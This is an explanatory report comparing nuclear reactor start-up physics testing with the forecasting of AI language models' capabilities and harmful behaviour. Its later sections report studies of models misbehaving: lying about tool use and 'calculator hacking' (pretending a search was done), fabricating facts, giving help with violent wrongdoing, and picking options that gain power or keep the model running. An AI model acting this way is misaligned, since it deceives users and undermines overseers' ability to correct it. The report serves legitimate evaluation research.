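A bank consists of rods in several parts of the core, so a local fault changes its total worth very little. The larger rods at Palo Verde have 12 fingers each. If one finger in a bank of eight such rods loses its absorber, the bank loses roughly 1% of its worth, because it has 96 fingers in total. The review limit for a bank is typically 10 or 15%. Westinghouse therefore judges that the tests would probably miss the loss of absorber from one finger but might detect a loss from several.

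Misplaced fuel is hard to find at zero power for a similar reason. An assembly in the wrong position changes the power around it but hardly changes the reactivity of the whole core, so the boron concentration and the bank worths stay close to their predicted values. Detectors near the misplaced assembly are much more likely to register the change once the reactor is at power.

A symmetry test will miss a mistake that the manufacturer makes in a whole batch of fuel if the assemblies sit in a regular pattern, because the core remains symmetric. To catch it, operators have to rely on the boron concentration or a comparison with the predicted power distribution.

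The temperature coefficient is insensitive to many faults. In the NRC example from the first section, 500 ppm of boron shifts the coefficient by 9 pcm per °F, so a boron error of 50 ppm would shift it by only 0.9, well inside Kewaunee's limit of 3. Engineers also typically correct the predicted coefficient for the measured boron concentration before comparing it with the measurement. This keeps one fault from counting twice, but it removes the part of the discrepancy due to boron.

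No start-up test is effective at finding deposits on the fuel, because deposits usually build up slowly during operation. They can trap boron from the water and keep heat in the fuel, and both effects reduce reactivity. Plant staff look for them by monitoring the water's flow, temperature and chemistry, and how power is distributed along the core's height.

Two faults can also cancel each other in the measured value. Chemical analysis gives the total boron in the water, but boron-10 does nearly all of the absorbing, and it gradually burns away. Take an invented core with a predicted boron concentration of 1,500 ppm, whose fuel is 240 pcm less reactive than the designers intended. At 8 pcm per ppm, it needs 30 ppm less boron, or 1,470 ppm. If the boron in the water has also lost 2% of its boron-10, the operators need more of it to absorb the same number of neutrons:

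1,470 / 0.98 = 1,500 ppm

The measurement matches the prediction exactly even though both the fuel and the boron differ from what the engineers assumed, and repeating the test would give the same result. Palo Verde's staff can separate the effects of the two differences because they regularly analyse which forms of boron the water contains.

### Errors that testing causes

Zero-power tests require operators to do things they rarely do. To measure rod worth at Palo Verde, they had to temporarily modify the rod control and core protection systems so that they could insert the banks in an unusual order. Special procedures allowed them to work outside the normal operating limits. They also had to coordinate frequent changes in rod position, boron and temperature with the test staff.

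In *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*, Lochbaum (2016) explains why this is risky. Workers stay proficient at tasks they perform every day or week, but when they have not done a task for a long time, they may have forgotten the steps, or the steps may have changed. Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group with no stake in shorter outages.

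Staff may also use a wrong test result to run the plant. Westinghouse considers this unlikely to take the reactor outside its safety analysis, because the error would have to be large enough to do so and in the dangerous direction, yet small enough to pass the test's criteria. When a measured value is less conservative than the predicted one, plants typically keep the prediction in their operating instructions.

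The second search nevertheless showed that rod worth measurements and the reactivity computer were still causing operational problems and delays. One problem was that a method for measuring rod worth while the core is subcritical processed the detector signals incorrectly, which affected results at many plants over several cycles.

The two searches together found only one case in which a bank measurement had revealed a rod worth error, and the mistake was in the test. For many cycles, the operators had used a wrong position for a fully inserted rod that differed from the one in the engineers' model. According to Westinghouse, the error would have been very unlikely under STAR, because engineers would already have included the long-standing difference in the code's bias.

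That is a weak defence. If the model had the right position and the test had the wrong one, including the difference in the bias would have adjusted a sound prediction to fit a faulty measurement. Later predictions and measurements would have agreed, so nobody would have had a reason to look for the cause. The case is a reason to distrust the test, and also to avoid assuming that a record of past tests is free of error.

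### Four grounds for skipping two tests

STAR removes the zero-power measurements of rod worth and the temperature coefficient. The boron measurement stays. Westinghouse gives four grounds for the change:

1. For each purpose of a dropped test, there is another method.
2. That method is at least as effective.
3. Predictions are about as accurate as measurements, provided the core, fuel and rods remain similar to those used to validate the code.
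4. The safety analysis has enough margin to cover the known errors in the predictions.

To support the first two, the engineers used plant histories, the incident databases and their own judgement to rate each test as good, fair or poor at revealing each problem. They then compared the standard programme with the reduced one, problem by problem. The ratings make the reasoning easy to follow, but they are not measured detection rates.

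The comparison showed that the rod worth test also gave evidence that the rods were coupled. STAR therefore added a closer analysis of how each rod drops, including how it slows near the bottom of its guide tube and rebounds. Palo Verde proposed to omit this analysis because its rods normally stay attached to their drive shafts during refuelling and staff can check the connection by eye.

A calculation and a later measurement replace the dropped measurement of the temperature coefficient. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) describes the procedure. Engineers adjust the predicted coefficient of the water using the boron concentration measured at zero power, and check the result against the safety limit. Operators must then measure the coefficient at power and confirm that it is within the limit, no later than seven days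 after the core has produced 40 days' worth of full-power energy. Entergy reports that Waterford, which used STAR in 2008, obtained −13.7 pcm per °F against a predicted −11.6, within the tolerance of 5.

This measurement is less independent than the one it replaces. At Waterford, operators changed the water temperature by about 5°F and recorded the change in power. Engineers then converted the power change into reactivity by multiplying it by a predicted coefficient, so an error in that coefficient would carry over into the result.

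Even if predictions are as accurate as measurements, a measurement can still be useful. If the two have independent errors, each with a spread of 4%, the error in their average has a spread of 4% / √2, or 2.8%. The measurement may also expose a mistake far larger than the usual error. But the difference between the two has a spread of 4% × √2, or 5.7%, so moderate mismatches will be common, and they will come from errors in the measurement about as often as from errors in the prediction.

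The lost information matters less because the safety analysis includes a margin for ordinary errors in rod worth. That margin does not cover a gross error, so engineers have to rule one out by other means.

### The case for keeping the measurements

Dropping the zero-power tests can delay the discovery of a fault until the reactor is producing power. Operators found half of the recorded uncoupled rods at zero power, before the core was generating much heat. Under STAR, they would have to find such rods through rod drops, position indicators or visual checks, or else with detectors once the reactor is at power. The NRC accepted this because the symmetry test at power is also effective at finding uncoupled rods.

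The remaining zero-power measurement also has to support more conclusions. *Reduce Fuel-Related Operating Costs Through Statistics-Driven Innovations* (2020), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, warns that plants may have to rely more heavily on boron measurements and allow a larger margin for their errors. This could matter because, as the boron-10 example shows, a single number can be right even when two of the assumptions behind it are wrong, and fewer other measurements would be available to reveal the mistakes.

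Skipping rod worth measurements can gradually weaken the argument for skipping them, because that argument depends on past comparisons between measured and predicted worths. Plants that stop measuring add no new comparisons, while fuel designs and codes continue to change. Arizona Public Service, which operates Palo Verde, still compares its models with plant data and adjusts their biases when necessary. But boron and power measurements provide only indirect evidence about rods that are almost fully withdrawn in normal operation.

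Supporters of the programme reply that each test puts the plant in an abnormal condition and places an extra burden on the operators, and that errors in the tests have caused real trouble. EPRI makes the same argument, but safety is not the only motive, since it also estimates that a package including less frequent fuel cleaning would save $1 million to $5 million a year. In the incident reports that Westinghouse searched, bank measurements caused problems more often than they revealed them.

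The reply is convincing for a single reload of a familiar design, because a gross error in rod worth is unlikely and several other checks remain. It is a weaker reason for every plant to stop measuring. If some plants with similar cores kept measuring, engineers would have a better chance of noticing that an old bias no longer applied.

### Later alternatives

Westinghouse now sells several ways to shorten the tests. Its Alternate Rod Worth Verification replaces the rod worth measurement with a statistical analysis of the predicted worths, done before the outage, and with observations that staff already make during refuelling. The product draws on STAR but does not directly extend it. According to Westinghouse's June 2021 flyer *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)*, each project includes a study to confirm that the new programme can identify safety-significant problems at least as well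 as the plant's existing one.

The evidence for it comes from more than 3,000 bank measurements in over 400 start-ups. However, the measurements used the company's own advanced methods, so they are not fully independent of its predictions. If the cycle meets all the programme's requirements, the plant can also postpone its first measurement of the power distribution until 50% power. This saves time but delays one of the main ways of finding misplaced fuel.

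Subcritical physics testing still measures rod worth, but before the core becomes critical. As in the loading of the HTTR, engineers infer reactivity from the neutron level, which changes when operators move a bank. They correct the count rate for the changing distribution of neutrons and calculate the worth from it. Westinghouse's *Reload Physics Test Program Optimization* compares the options:

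| Method | Is rod worth measured? | Use | Time added to the outage | Conditions on each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic rod worth measurement | Yes | over 400 applications | 4–8 hours | No |
| Subcritical physics testing | Yes | over 50 applications before 2023 | 1 hour or less | No |
| STAR | No | 8 US stations | None | Yes |
| Alternate rod worth verification | No | delivered to 2 utilities | None | Yes |

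The NRC has given the first three a general approval. It has not given one to alternate rod worth verification, but a typical plant can adopt it under a rule that allows some changes without the NRC's prior permission.

Subcritical testing avoids much of the trade-off between saving time and keeping the measurement. But it depends more on calculation than boron dilution does, and the signal-processing mistake that affected many plants occurred in this kind of measurement.

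### Which cores qualify

Only the methods that skip the measurement come with conditions, because their reliability depends on how closely the new core matches the old ones. The NRC allowed STAR only for cores "well characterized by an existing database", and at first only for the plants that had helped to develop it. Palo Verde had to justify using STAR separately, even though its reactors came from the same designer. Its engineers checked whether differences in the fuel, rods, detectors and refuelling procedures would create new problems or make old ones harder to find.

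A plant with permission to drop a measurement must still show before each cycle that its core qualifies. The conditions cover core design, fabrication, refuelling, start-up testing and the age of the control rods. The Palo Verde proposal applies only if every full-strength control rod is of a newer, more crack-resistant type. New fuel can also restrict how engineers justify their predictions. Palo Verde was trying out assemblies with fuel rods 0.374 inches across instead of 0.382, which changes the ratio of water to fuel metal by more than the 2% allowed for extrapolating from an earlier cycle. For the first full cycle with such fuel, engineers would have to compare their predictions with those of a second, independent code.

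The design code must also have a proven record at the plant. Westinghouse compared predictions with measurements from recent Palo Verde cycles for single-bank worth, total rod worth and the temperature coefficient, and concluded that the errors met the programme's requirements. It removed the error figures and detailed conditions from the public version as proprietary, so the NRC can check them but outside experts cannot.

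The company expresses these errors as 95/95 limits, which give 95% confidence that at least 95% of all results, including future ones from similar cores, fall within them. The fewer comparisons the engineers have, the wider the limits must be. If the errors are normally distributed, two-sided limits must extend about 3.4 standard deviations on either side of the average with ten comparisons, but only about 2.2 with a hundred. With a standard deviation of 4%, the limit would shrink from 13.5% to 8.9%.

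Permission to skip the measurement therefore depends on a long record with similar cores. More comparisons of measured and predicted values narrow the limit only if the next core belongs to the same family. A first-of-a-kind reactor such as the HTTR has no comparable results from which to calculate a limit.

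## How accurately can an AI model's capabilities be predicted?

AI developers also predict how a new system will perform from a record of similar ones. Before they train a large model, they train many small models in the same way and extend the pattern in the results to the larger size. This works best for training error, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and less well for capabilities, which matter more to users and regulators.

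### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The training error, which developers call loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% (e⁻²), and a lower loss means better predictions. Developers usually measure loss on text they kept out of the training data.

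Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use the most common formula for it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training text. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of small runs. A scaling law is only a curve that has fitted many models well, whereas a reactor design code starts from measured properties of atomic nuclei.

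The computing power that goes into a training run, or compute, is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. If developers always divide it between size and text in the best way, the formula simplifies to

L(C) = E + k/C^γ

Take an invented developer who trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.32. The first increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.28, or 70% as much. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase achieves 70% of the previous reduction. For a model with 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, the prediction is

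2.32 − 0.196 − 0.137 − 0.096 = 1.89

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the middle loss had been 2.59 or 2.61, the prediction would have been 1.95 or 1.82, respectively. An error of 0.01 in one small run would change the prediction by about 0.06.

Such errors are easy to make, because the result of a training run depends on settings that the developers choose, such as how far each step adjusts the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they got no usable curve. With 64 combinations they got a curve that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

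The same researchers describe an error that affected the whole field. The two most influential studies of scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how quickly the amount of training text should increase with model size. The 2020 study favoured larger models over more text, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly affect small models.

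Small runs can also mislead when developers change the design, because some improvements help a small model only a little and a large one a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design is 1.1 times as efficient as another at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale might reject it.

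### The GPT-4 predictions

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run. The final loss was close to the predicted value.

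OpenAI also predicted one capability, measured by GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval. In this test, a model writes short programs and a computer checks whether they work. The company based its prediction on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, so their results on those give no trend to extend.

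Both predictions were blind, which makes them better evidence than most later work, but they concern a single model. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the fit. The company also wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew, while GPT-4 did well, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong.

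### Why a good prediction of loss can give a bad prediction of a score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that OpenAI wanted to predict a model's capabilities, not just its loss, before training, in order to make better decisions about safety and release. They then examine why capabilities are harder to predict than loss, using multiple-choice tests because the scoring is simple enough to follow step by step.

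Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Much like loss, this probability improves steadily with compute. The next step compares it with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, and the model gets the mark if the correct answer is the most probable. The comparison and the mark both depend on the wrong answers, and a scaling law for loss contains no information about them.

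Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-choice question. It is right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong answers, giving each 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Its error on the correct answer, −ln 0.4 = 0.92, is the same in both cases. A weaker model that assigned only 0.3 to the correct answer, and no more than 0.25 to any wrong answer, would have a larger error of 1.20 and still be right.

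Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models and twelve sets of questions. For each question, they calculated how closely the score correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the listed alternatives, and fell further when they marked each question right or wrong. The other question sets showed similar patterns.

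When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because there is no reason for these changes to cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question separately. This might work, since the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together. However, for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

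Long tasks also magnify forecast errors. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the model has a 95% chance of success at each, it completes the task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 96% per step, it completes the task 44% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the forecast for each step produces an error of eight points in the forecast for the task.

### How often scores follow a simple trend

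*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, all established tests that developers commonly use, to see whether scores improved smoothly as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The trend also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test that asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, models trained on one collection of text appeared to improve faster than models trained on another when loss was measured on ordinary web text. When it was measured on program code, the order reversed. A forecaster has to choose this text before seeing the scores, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

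Trends did not always carry over between studies either. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, which used different model designs and question formats. Three of them showed clearly different trends there. On one test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The difference on a test called BoolQ was less worrying because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend.

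Lourie, Hu and Cho's figure of 39% measures how often a simple curve fitted the results, not how often forecasts succeed. A forecaster with a more flexible curve might handle some of the sudden jumps. The models were also small by current standards and came from two projects, which may share unknown biases. The safer conclusion is that forecasters have to check each test separately before they extrapolate it. An average over dozens of tests follows compute more closely than most single tests do, but a prediction of the average can be right even when the predictions for individual tests are wrong, as can happen with the total worth of the control rods.

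### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues got better results by predicting a loss specific to each test. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the results of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, so this was a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's.

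The method has two steps. The first uses the scaling law to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the test, instead of its loss on general text. The second converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

which runs from the level of guessing up to 100%. The researchers fitted this curve to about 1,400 results from finished and partly trained ladder models. When they tried to predict accuracy from size and text in a single step, the average error was more than 30 percentage points. With both steps it was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

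On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the predictions were within 2 points for both targets, so the errors on the other four must have averaged more than 6 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, an average error of 4 points would mean a standard deviation of about 5, and a tolerance that covered 95% of results would have to allow 10 points either way. Part of that error would come from the measurement, because on a test with 500 questions, chance alone gives the score of a model that gets half of them right a standard deviation of about 2 points.

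Errors in the two steps can also cancel, as they did in the first calculations for the HTTR. For the 7-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, the predicted loss was 11.4% off, and the curve that converts loss into accuracy was 4.3% off when given the true loss. The combined prediction was only 1.8% off. A forecaster who saw only the combined error would trust the method too much. Bhagia and colleagues had left BoolQ out of their eight main tests because its results were too noisy.

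These predictions were not blind, because the researchers compared several versions of the method by their errors on the target models. Measuring loss on general web text, for example, cut the relative error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% for the smaller target, but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger one. Choosing the better version for each test afterwards would give a smaller error than a real forecaster could expect. The question format also helped. The method compares the probabilities of the full answers, because models can answer in the usual format, by choosing a letter, only once they have several billion parameters.

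### Forecasts fixed in advance

The best recent blind test comes from Marin, an open project that publishes its training results as they arrive. In 2026 it was training a model with about 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. On 25 August, Li and Liu (2026, *Meta Models*) froze a forecast of the model's loss. About a month later, they compared it with 14 measurements taken after the freeze.

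One forecast of a large Marin training run used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that finds patterns in tables of numbers. The inputs were the records of four smaller Marin runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. The forecast's average error on the later measurements was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own scaling law, which used only the four smaller runs.

TabPFN was more accurate than the scaling law only when it had the early measurements. Without them, its average error was 0.0788, worse than the scaling law's. Reactor operators similarly update their estimates during fuel loading. Developers can use this kind of forecast to notice early in training that a run is off course, but not to predict what the model will be like before training starts.

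All 14 measurements fell inside the forecast's 90% range, but they came from consecutive stages of one run, so they are closer to one successful test than to 14 independent ones. The comparison ended 14.61% of the way through training, where the run was logged as crashed. The forecast of the final loss, which a developer would most want to check, is therefore still untested.

Li and Liu also tried the method on test scores, though not blind. They used the results of smaller models to predict the average accuracy of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters on ten tests. The average error was 1.62 percentage points, but the method underestimated the strongest models. An acceptance check would especially need to avoid underestimates, because an unexpectedly capable model is the most likely to need stronger safeguards.

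Blind forecasts of large models are still rare, although *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) includes some for the behaviour of GPT-5.4. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a public benchmark that tests whether language models can predict the course of training runs, which could help build a record of such forecasts.

### Predicting one score from others

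Developers can also predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most of them. A few underlying numbers therefore account for much of the variation in scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used such numbers in scaling laws in place of model size and compute.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, repeating the procedure ten times. On 35 of 49 tests, the median error was below 15% of the true score. That is accurate enough to decide which tests to skip, but a 15% error on a score of 60 is 9 points. The method also requires a finished model with some known scores, much as one rod bank's worth might be predicted from the measured worths of the others. A scaling law can make a prediction before the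 model is trained, which is closer to predicting a core's behavior before the fuel is loaded.

A common capability scale takes this idea further and gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests in this way. The underlying method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (December 2025). It assumes that the expected score of model m on test b is

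score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(Cₘ − D_b)))

where Cₘ is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve for that test. Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose an invented test has a difficulty of 138 and a steepness of 0.1. A model rated 127 would score 25% on it, and one rated 149 would score 75%.

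The scale is useful for forecasting because a rating based on many tests is less noisy than a score on one test, and forecasters can follow it across generations of models after older tests have become too easy. Ratings are fitted to test results, however, so a new model has none until it has been tested. Even a correct forecast of the rating would not show which tasks the model can do, because two models with the same rating may have different strengths. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A check that compares predicted with measured ratings would need those estimates to set its tolerance.

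### What later training adds

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This second stage has become a large source of capability, and pretraining loss does not measure what it adds.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that show the size of the gap. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures and argued that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

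Kaplan's comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, these are the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, yet their ratings span 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower rating than o1 or o3. A forecaster who ranked these models by loss would have got the order wrong, even knowing every loss exactly. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a smaller spread, with ratings of 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal loss.

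This seems to contradict a finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 study, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities. But that finding holds for pretrained models trained on the same data. Researchers can also use it only to match one model to another, not to predict what either can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

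A high loss does not rule out high capability either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability never produces it and has an infinite loss on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower limit on capability but no upper limit. The upper limit matters more for a safety check.

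Loss can also depart from its past trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Extending the first line by six months would have predicted a fall of 0.011, whereas the second line gives 0.078. Some of the change could be an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text. If the change is real, extrapolation by date failed, and outsiders often have no other method. OpenAI's engineers knew the size and design of each model and may have predicted its loss well.

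### What compute reveals

Compute predicts loss well while the training method stays the same, as it does within a model ladder. It is a much weaker guide between methods and across years. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers need only a thirty-sixth of the compute to reach the same capability two years later, so a forecast based on compute alone would soon be too low.

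Kaplan writes that such algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable available. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so predictions based on those estimates started from a wrong input. The 10²⁶ figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

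Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer with more of it can run more experiments and train larger models, so compute gives some indication of what a company may achieve over several years. But predictions of a particular model's capability based on compute are too imprecise for a measured score to confirm or contradict them.

The table lists the errors by quantity and method. In the last column, a familiar model is one that closely resembles the models used to make the prediction, except in size.

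| Quantity | Method | Error | Blind? | Familiar kind of model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | Scaling law, from runs with at most 1/10,000 of the compute | Small, no figure published | Yes | Yes, but far larger |
| GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval | Trend from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute | Mostly small, no figure published | Yes | Yes, but far larger |
| Marin's loss up to 14.61% of training | TabPFN with five early measurements (Li and Liu) | 0.022 on average | Yes | Yes, but larger |
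| The same | Marin's scaling law | 0.058 on average | Yes | Yes, but larger |
| Accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | Model ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 4 points on average, under 2 on four tests | No | Yes |
| Average accuracy on ten tests | TabPFN (Li and Liu) | 1.6 points on average | No | Yes |
| Hidden scores of models already tested | The same models' other scores (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*) | Median below 15% on 35 of 49 tests | No | Yes |
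| OpenAI's loss after February 2026 | Line through earlier results (Cotra and Denain) | Actual fall seven times as fast | No | Unclear |
| Capability index after reinforcement learning | Pretraining loss alone (Kaplan's figures) | Up to 22 points between models with equal loss | No | No, the later training differed |

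## How accurately can an AI model's behaviour be predicted?

A capability score describes a model at its best. Behaviour depends on what people ask of the model, and a harmful behaviour may appear only once in many thousands of conversations. Developers try to predict behaviour in three situations. They may have a sample of a finished model's answers and want to know how often a behaviour will occur in wide use. They may know how they will train a model and want to know how it will then behave. Or they may have watched a model in one setting, such as a chat, and want to know what it will do in another. Forecasts from a sample of answers are the most developed, and researchers have published the errors in these forecasts.

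### From a small test to wide use

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 requests for dangerous information and gets no harmful answer. If one such request in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, the developer would still see none in about 90% of such tests, yet a million requests would produce about 100.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from the same 1,000 requests. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that doesn't produce the unwanted behaviour on one try may produce it on another. The researchers call the probability that it does so on any one try the request's elicitation probability, p. They can estimate p by repeating the request many times. They can also pick one specific harmful answer and calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which can reveal a p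 of one in a million without a million attempts.

Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p, so the researchers study how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Statistical theory allows three shapes for the upper end of such a distribution, and the researchers assume the one that gives a straight line:

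ψ(n) = A + B ln n

Here ψ(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds. The method fits A and B to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger n.

In an invented test, one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and to 1.78 at 100,000, where the forecast for the highest p is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The developer should therefore expect one request among 100,000 to work about once in 60 tries, even though no request in the test came close to working reliably. Reactor operators extrapolate in a similar way during fuel loading.

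Like scaling laws, the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second value had been 10^(−4.2), the forecast would have fallen to 0.9%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must typically have missed by a factor of more than a thousand. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average error in p itself was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method gave too low a value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores,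 did so 72% of the time and had a larger average error.

Forecasts were more accurate for a milder kind of misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power or keep it running. The average error in the highest p was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases where no instruction in the test had raised p above 50%. A developer needs a forecast most in those cases, because the test has not exposed a problem.

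A model can also be risky when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63%.

The largest forecasts went three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but widely used models answer billions of queries a day. The researchers also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when they learn what a model refuses, and the formula does not account for that.

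### Rates predicted before release and observed afterwards

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. A separate model grades the new answers for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of answers that show it is the predicted rate. After release, the same grader scores the new model's real conversations.

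For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These six show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
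| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The prediction for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

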